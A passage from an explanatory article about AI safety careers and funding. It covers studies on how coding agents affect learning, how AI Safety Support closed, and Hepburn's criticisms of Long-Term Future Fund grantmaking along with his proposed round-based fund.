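Employers now want evidence that a project can provide. The 38 leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2025 strongly recommended working in public by showing projects, writing posts and building useful things with AI. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers want people who can lead work independently and have shown it through years of experience or "a few impressive projects". Ben West, who hires generalists, doubts that everyone should write publicly. In a comment on Marais's post, he said applicants should clearly demonstrate success at the work they want to be hired for, which is very close to Hepburn's view.

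This is a higher standard than Hepburn set in 2021. Telling people not to worry whether anyone else will care is a good way to get them started, but it won't reliably produce an impressive project. Eventually they have to choose problems that other people want solved.

Current guidance also gives structured programmes a larger role. BlueDot's courses came first among the steps that leaders recommended to 80,000 Hours, followed by several fellowships. Some thought a course or fellowship gave people with one to three years of relevant experience enough background for work other than technical research. An independent project is now mostly a way into these programmes, or something to do between applications.

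### Projects in the age of coding agents

Hepburn's just-in-time learning depends on the learner getting stuck on a problem and having to learn something to get past it. When an AI agent writes the code, the learner can often get past the problem without learning anything.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something very similar. They gave 52 developers two tasks using an unfamiliar Python library, and gave half of them an AI chat assistant. The developers with AI scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards and weren't significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the developers without AI had met more errors and fixed them themselves. Seven people who asked the assistant only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Those groups are tiny, and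 people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been better learners.

Agents also make a finished project weaker evidence of skill. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that supplied only short generic snippets. The agent users completed more of the task but understood their own code less well. Among them, novices' code was as accurate as experts', so an employer looking only at the finished game couldn't have told the two groups apart.

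Employers elsewhere told Teichman that junior engineers often accept badly designed AI code that someone then has to rewrite, while senior engineers catch it. According to *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, technical fellowships often set coding interviews that applicants must pass without AI, even though people now routinely use it to write code. Someone who has built an entire portfolio with agents could do badly in these interviews.

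Both experiments used older models and lasted about an hour, so they can't show what happens over a six-month project. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites a broader review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, about two-thirds of which found that over-reliance led to superficial learning.

How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 54 participants, comparing an ordinary chatbot, an AI teacher and the paper's own system, which adds a workbench for running and debugging code. The people with the workbench learned most, regardless of how much they knew at the start. The trial was small and the researchers were testing their own system, but the result fits Shen and Tamkin's finding about errors.

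A newcomer following Hepburn today should therefore do most of the debugging themselves and ask the AI for explanations more than for code. That takes discipline, since in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. But beginners can also ask AI to check an experiment for silent errors or to name the tools they are missing, which they couldn't do in 2021. This deals with part of the objection that Hepburn couldn't answer.

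## What does he think is wrong with AI safety grantmaking, and how would he run a fund?

Hepburn's views on funders come mostly from applying for grants himself while advising other people on their applications. AISS received grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2021, according to records cited by the EA Forum. The Future Fund gave it a grant in 2022, but FTX, that fund's backer, collapsed that November. By 2023 AISS needed money again and was waiting to hear from the LTFF.

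### How AI Safety Support closed

On 30 July 2023 Hepburn announced that AISS was on an "indefinite pause". Work had stopped some time before, and he left open the possibility that someone else would restart it. The Australian charity behind AISS would keep supporting several other projects. He wrote that a lack of funding was part of the decision, but that he wasn't looking for offers. One commenter understood money to be the whole reason. When another asked him directly, he answered, "Yes, burnt out. Yes, lack of funds."

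The two causes were connected. AISS had run out of money while waiting for the LTFF's decision, and by then Hepburn knew that even if AISS got the grant, he wouldn't want to be running the organisation when it next needed funding.

A few weeks before the announcement, Hepburn had talked to someone rich enough to pay for AISS for a year. This donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF hadn't decided. They assumed the LTFF had plenty of money and was delaying because it knew of some problem with AISS. A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that the LTFF was short of money. He thought that if he had known this earlier, he could have won the donor over and perhaps helped the LTFF raise money too.

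The LTFF was indeed short of money. It had just under $1 million in reserve on 3 July 2023 and had been spending about $1 million a month. Open Philanthropy had provided roughly 45% of its funding in 2022, but *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) announced that summer that the two were separating. The LTFF had therefore put on hold about 40% of the grants above its funding bar, the minimum expected value at which it approves a grant. Hepburn inferred that AISS was above the bar, because he thought the LTFF would otherwise have rejected it already. That is plausible, but applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and an overworked fund can be slow to send rejections too.

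The LTFF's own report for January 2022 to April 2023 makes it look much faster, with 327 grants and a median response time of 29 days. In the comments under the report, someone who had applied at the end of April 2023 said they had emailed twice in four months and heard nothing, and a fund manager apologised. Another reader had just spoken to an applicant who didn't know that the LTFF was holding any grants back. The median and the complaints can both be accurate, because half of applicants wait longer than the median, and the median doesn't show how much longer.

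### Certainty before speed

Hepburn criticised AI safety grantmaking in a forum post during the 2023 or 2024 giving season, when charities appeal for end-of-year donations. He had put off writing it because he expected it to turn into an angry rant. He mainly argues that certainty about when a decision will arrive matters more than speed. In his view, an applicant who expects a decision in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than one who expects it in 90 days and gets it in 85. The second applicant waits 50 days longer but can plan around the date, while the first spends five days wondering whether to follow up with the funder and how much longer the decision will take.

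He thinks publishing average response times makes this worse. If the median is 30 days, an application on day 35 isn't late, and the answer could come tomorrow or in another month. Hepburn compares this to an Uber app that shows the average wait worldwide over the past year instead of the driver's location. He lost sleep over when to send another follow-up email, because he didn't want to seem pushy to the person deciding whether he would keep his job.

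Speed still matters to someone whose savings will last only two months. Lowe Lundin, who runs the LTFF's successor, argues in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that applicants who can't get money in time may take a PhD place or a secure job instead. If they were guaranteed an answer on day 90, they would at least know from day one how long they had to wait. But AISS's own case is an argument for better communication, because one honest email might have told the donor why the LTFF was hesitating, which a deadline alone wouldn't have done.

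He advises applicants to set their own deadline for an answer. If he ever applied again and the deadline passed without one, he would withdraw the next day. This ends the uncertainty, but it could lose a grant that was a week from approval, so it makes sense only for someone who has something else to do.

Hepburn also wants funders to treat renewals differently from first grants. He knew someone who had a year's funding, applied for a second year and was rejected. The funder may see only an unsuccessful application, but to the grantee it feels like "I got fired by someone I have never met". He compares the grantee to an employee whose manager never meets them, and whose next manager reads a written report and dismisses them without severance pay.

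He also tells funders to pay for a whole project or reject it. He cites the region-beta paradox, the idea that people can end up worse off in a tolerable situation than in a bad one, because only the bad one makes them act. A project given half its budget may struggle on for a year and then disappoint its funder, whereas a rejection would have sent its founder elsewhere. This rule is too strict for work that divides easily, such as a series of workshops, but it makes sense for a salary. Lundin likewise says that funding for small early-stage projects is often all-or-nothing.

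Rejections can also mislead people who never applied. In Hepburn's example, a funder rejects Project A because a better version might come along. The founder of Project B, a better version, hears that Project A couldn't get funding, concludes that funders don't want this kind of work, and gives up. The funder might have prevented this by explaining the rejection to Project A's founder in a sentence, provided the founder passed it on.

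After AISS closed, several people told Hepburn about their own experiences. Some had received grants more than once but found the process so unpleasant that they left their projects, or the field, without reapplying. At least one had drafted a post about their experience but didn't feel comfortable publishing it. A funder can't easily see these losses in its records, because someone who quit looks the same as someone who no longer needed money. Hepburn's sample is skewed, though, because people with a grievance were the most likely to contact him, and he acknowledged hearing many more bad stories since the announcement.

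### A fund with a closing date

In a separate forum comment, Hepburn described the fund he would run. Applications and donations would both open on day 1 and close on day 90, giving the fund a fixed budget and a fixed set of applicants. It would promise decisions by a date that was "embarrassingly achievable". Reviewers would compare the applications with each other rather than with a funding bar. Afterwards the fund would tell applicants and donors how much people had asked for and how much it had granted.

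Using grant rounds would remove two reasons for delay once a round has closed. A fund that accepts and decides on applications at any time may hold off on funding a good project in case a better one arrives next week. It may also delay an acceptance in the hope of raising more money.

Hepburn thinks deadlines help applicants too, because people procrastinate, sometimes until they never apply. He had probably applied more often to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) than to the LTFF, mostly because the SFF had deadlines. Funding rounds also made rejection easier to accept. When the SFF funded him once and not the next time, he could look at the new projects it had chosen and see that they were clearly awesome. This is in some tension with his complaint about renewals, since his own design would make existing grantees compete with everyone else. He seems to have objected most to being turned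 down by a stranger without being able to see why.

An invented example shows how the design would work and where it could go wrong. Suppose the fund raises $600,000 for each of two rounds. Five projects apply in each round, each asking for $200,000, and reviewers score them out of 10 by the same standard in both rounds.

| | Spring round | Autumn round |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the applicants | 9, 8, 7, 6, 3 | 8, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
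| Grants by rank alone | 9, 8, 7 | 8, 4, 3 |
| Grants with a minimum score of 5 | 9, 8, 7 | 8, with $400,000 left over |

In spring the fund would announce $1 million in requests and $600,000 in grants. Hepburn says the funding gap lies somewhere between the two totals. In this example it is $200,000 if the project scoring 3 wasn't worth funding at any budget. He also hopes that rejected applicants will realise the fund was short of money and become donors or fundraisers. Only the project scoring 6 was rejected for lack of money, and its founder would need to know its rank to be sure.

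If the fund relies on ranking alone, it pays for projects scoring 4 and 3 in autumn after turning away a 6 in spring, so the design does fund weak projects in a weak round. The simplest remedy is a minimum score, with any leftover money carried into the next round. Reviewers would still have to compare projects across rounds, but only the weakest ones, and they could still meet the deadline.

How often this would happen depends on the fund's size. At the LTFF's rate in early 2023, a 90-day round would have drawn about 270 applications, so their average quality would vary less between rounds than in a new fund that drew 20. Donations may vary more than quality does. A fund with a permanent bar can also change its standard. When money became scarce in late 2022, the LTFF raised its bar so much that it estimated the new one would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

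### Urgent grants and the Lightspeed experiment

One commenter agreed with Hepburn that EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, should have gone back to rounds once money was no longer abundant. A grantmaker disagreed, writing that many of the most valuable grants need a very quick decision and that some applications take far longer to assess than others. With rounds, easy cases wait longer than necessary, and a fund has to reject promising ones that it can't assess in time.

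Hepburn accepted the trade-off and said he had been glad of quick decisions himself. He thought different funds should serve different needs. The LTFF had ended up with one application form for everybody, so it couldn't tell any particular applicant what to expect. His own fund would not serve people who needed a fast answer or a long investigation.

He also asked why nobody had repeated Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 funding round run by Oliver Habryka, chief executive of Lightcone Infrastructure and an LTFF fund manager. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) promised an answer within 14 days to applicants who opted into the round's quick "venture grants", and within 30 to 60 days to the rest. Hepburn thought the round took longer than expected but that its organisers communicated well, and he wanted to see it again. He was puzzled that it used the SFF's S-Process,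 in which evaluators assess projects and funders decide how much to rely on each evaluator. As far as he knew, nobody had run that process quickly.

Habryka replied that Hepburn had misunderstood. Alongside their main process, both Lightspeed and the SFF let a large group of people each make fast "speculation grants" on their own, which Habryka called by far the fastest mechanism he knew of. He said Lightspeed had told everyone within two weeks whether they would get one, and had announced its main decisions on time or perhaps a week or two late. His reply answers the concern about speed well, but it also supports Hepburn's idea of separate services, since the fast grants and the scheduled main round serve different applicants.

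Lightspeed's problem was its own running costs. Habryka said the round distributed about $10 million, which matches the $9.62 million in recommendations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported. The round used about eight months of Lightcone staff time, much of it his own, and he thought running it again would be unsustainable without roughly $500,000 a year. Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for it, and Lightcone was dealing with a lawsuit from FTX. Hepburn's design doesn't include a budget for the people who would run it. Those costs would take up a larger share of a small fund's money, because arranging reviewers and meeting a deadline takes much of the same work whether the fund gives away $1 million or $10 million.

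### His verdict on the Long-Term Future Fund

In his harshest comment, made after AISS closed, Hepburn said he was "starting to think" that the LTFF was a net harm. He had mostly believed that, despite its flaws, it was better than nothing. When someone pointed out that people could choose not to apply, he answered that this was a big part of the problem, because people who had a bad experience with the LTFF often stopped applying anywhere, and their projects ended. Others, he said, heard the stories privately and never started, or decided not to donate. He was still encouraging people to apply.

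In another, more considered comment, he said he didn't think the LTFF should shut down, because it "clearly does good that no one else is trying to do". But he thought nobody designing a fund from scratch would produce the LTFF as it was. He doubted it could fix its problems and thought its existence discouraged anyone else from trying.

The case for the LTFF rests on what it has funded. Lundin counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, and says many organisations got their first money from it. In June 2022, it granted $316,000 to the MATS fellowship. The LTFF also has some outside support. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its recommendations.

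The LTFF was a net harm only if the harm from discouraging people outweighed all of that, and Hepburn's private conversations aren't enough to show that it did. His claim about crowding out is easier to check. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF at the end, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that several other funders had set up large grantmaking programmes in recent years. The LTFF was still running when they did, so it can't have kept everyone out.

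### What funders changed in 2025 and 2026

Linch, calebp and Habryka (2024), in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, said the LTFF would try returning to rounds. Applications were due by 15 February 2025, with decisions promised by 31 March. Two of the reasons were close to Hepburn's: applicants would know when to expect an answer, and donors would see more clearly what their money had done. The third was a chance to reset the funding bar, which Hepburn wanted to do without. The LTFF also dealt with part of the grantmaker's objection by keeping a fast track for urgent requests, with a higher bar.

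There is no evidence that Hepburn caused the change. The announcement doesn't mention him, and the LTFF had used rounds before. Asya Bergal recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund ran three rounds a year, with around 50 applications each, when she joined in 2020. After becoming chair in 2021, she pushed for rolling applications, which she believed Ozzie Gooen had suggested.

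Communication was still a problem. The application page for the 2025 round said that grants had to end by 31 August, and applicants had to ask whether they would need to return unspent money. Four days before the deadline, Parikh told them that the LTFF had just managed to lift the restriction. Linda Linsefors asked what had caused it and said she couldn't think of any explanation.

The return to rounds may not have lasted. When a reader of *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)* (2025) asked about the next round, Parikh wasn't sure but thought it would probably be in the next quarter. By spring 2026 *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders, listed the LTFF as accepting rolling applications. The LTFF had kept its form open between rounds, though, so the listing isn't conclusive. EA Funds later admitted in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*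 that some applicants had "waited too long for decisions", particularly when it was short of staff.

The LTFF closed in August 2026. Parikh's reasons were mostly about its managers, who had other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants that excited him most were also legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. He didn't give applicants' experiences as a reason. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund.

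Lundin's fund still accepts applications at any time, a practice Hepburn wanted to replace, and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It has a full-time team, whereas the LTFF's managers were part-time, and Lundin says quick and reliable replies are a top priority. He declined to promise a response time until the fund could keep to it, and said a quarterly report due before the end of 2026 would include an update on its figures. Hepburn would presumably approve of the caution, but for now applicants have no reply date to plan around.

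Other funders use rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set a deadline of 22 April 2026 for its main round. *We're building grantmaking AI public funding infrastructure* describes a $1 million round that the funding directory grantmaking.ai planned with Manifund, another funding platform.

Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, is the nearest thing to Hepburn's design. It uses the S-Process, and Parikh expected its first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds about every three months. People can apply at any time, and funders put money into a particular round, so reviewers know roughly how much they have to spend. Small donors can't take part directly, though. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* says anyone giving away at least $100,000 this year is welcome as a funder.

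*Lightcone Commons* also proposes to cover costs through a 3% platform fee and a 2% fee for evaluators, with discounts for large funders. At the full rate, a $10 million round would bring in $500,000, the amount Habryka had said he needed each year to run Lightspeed again.
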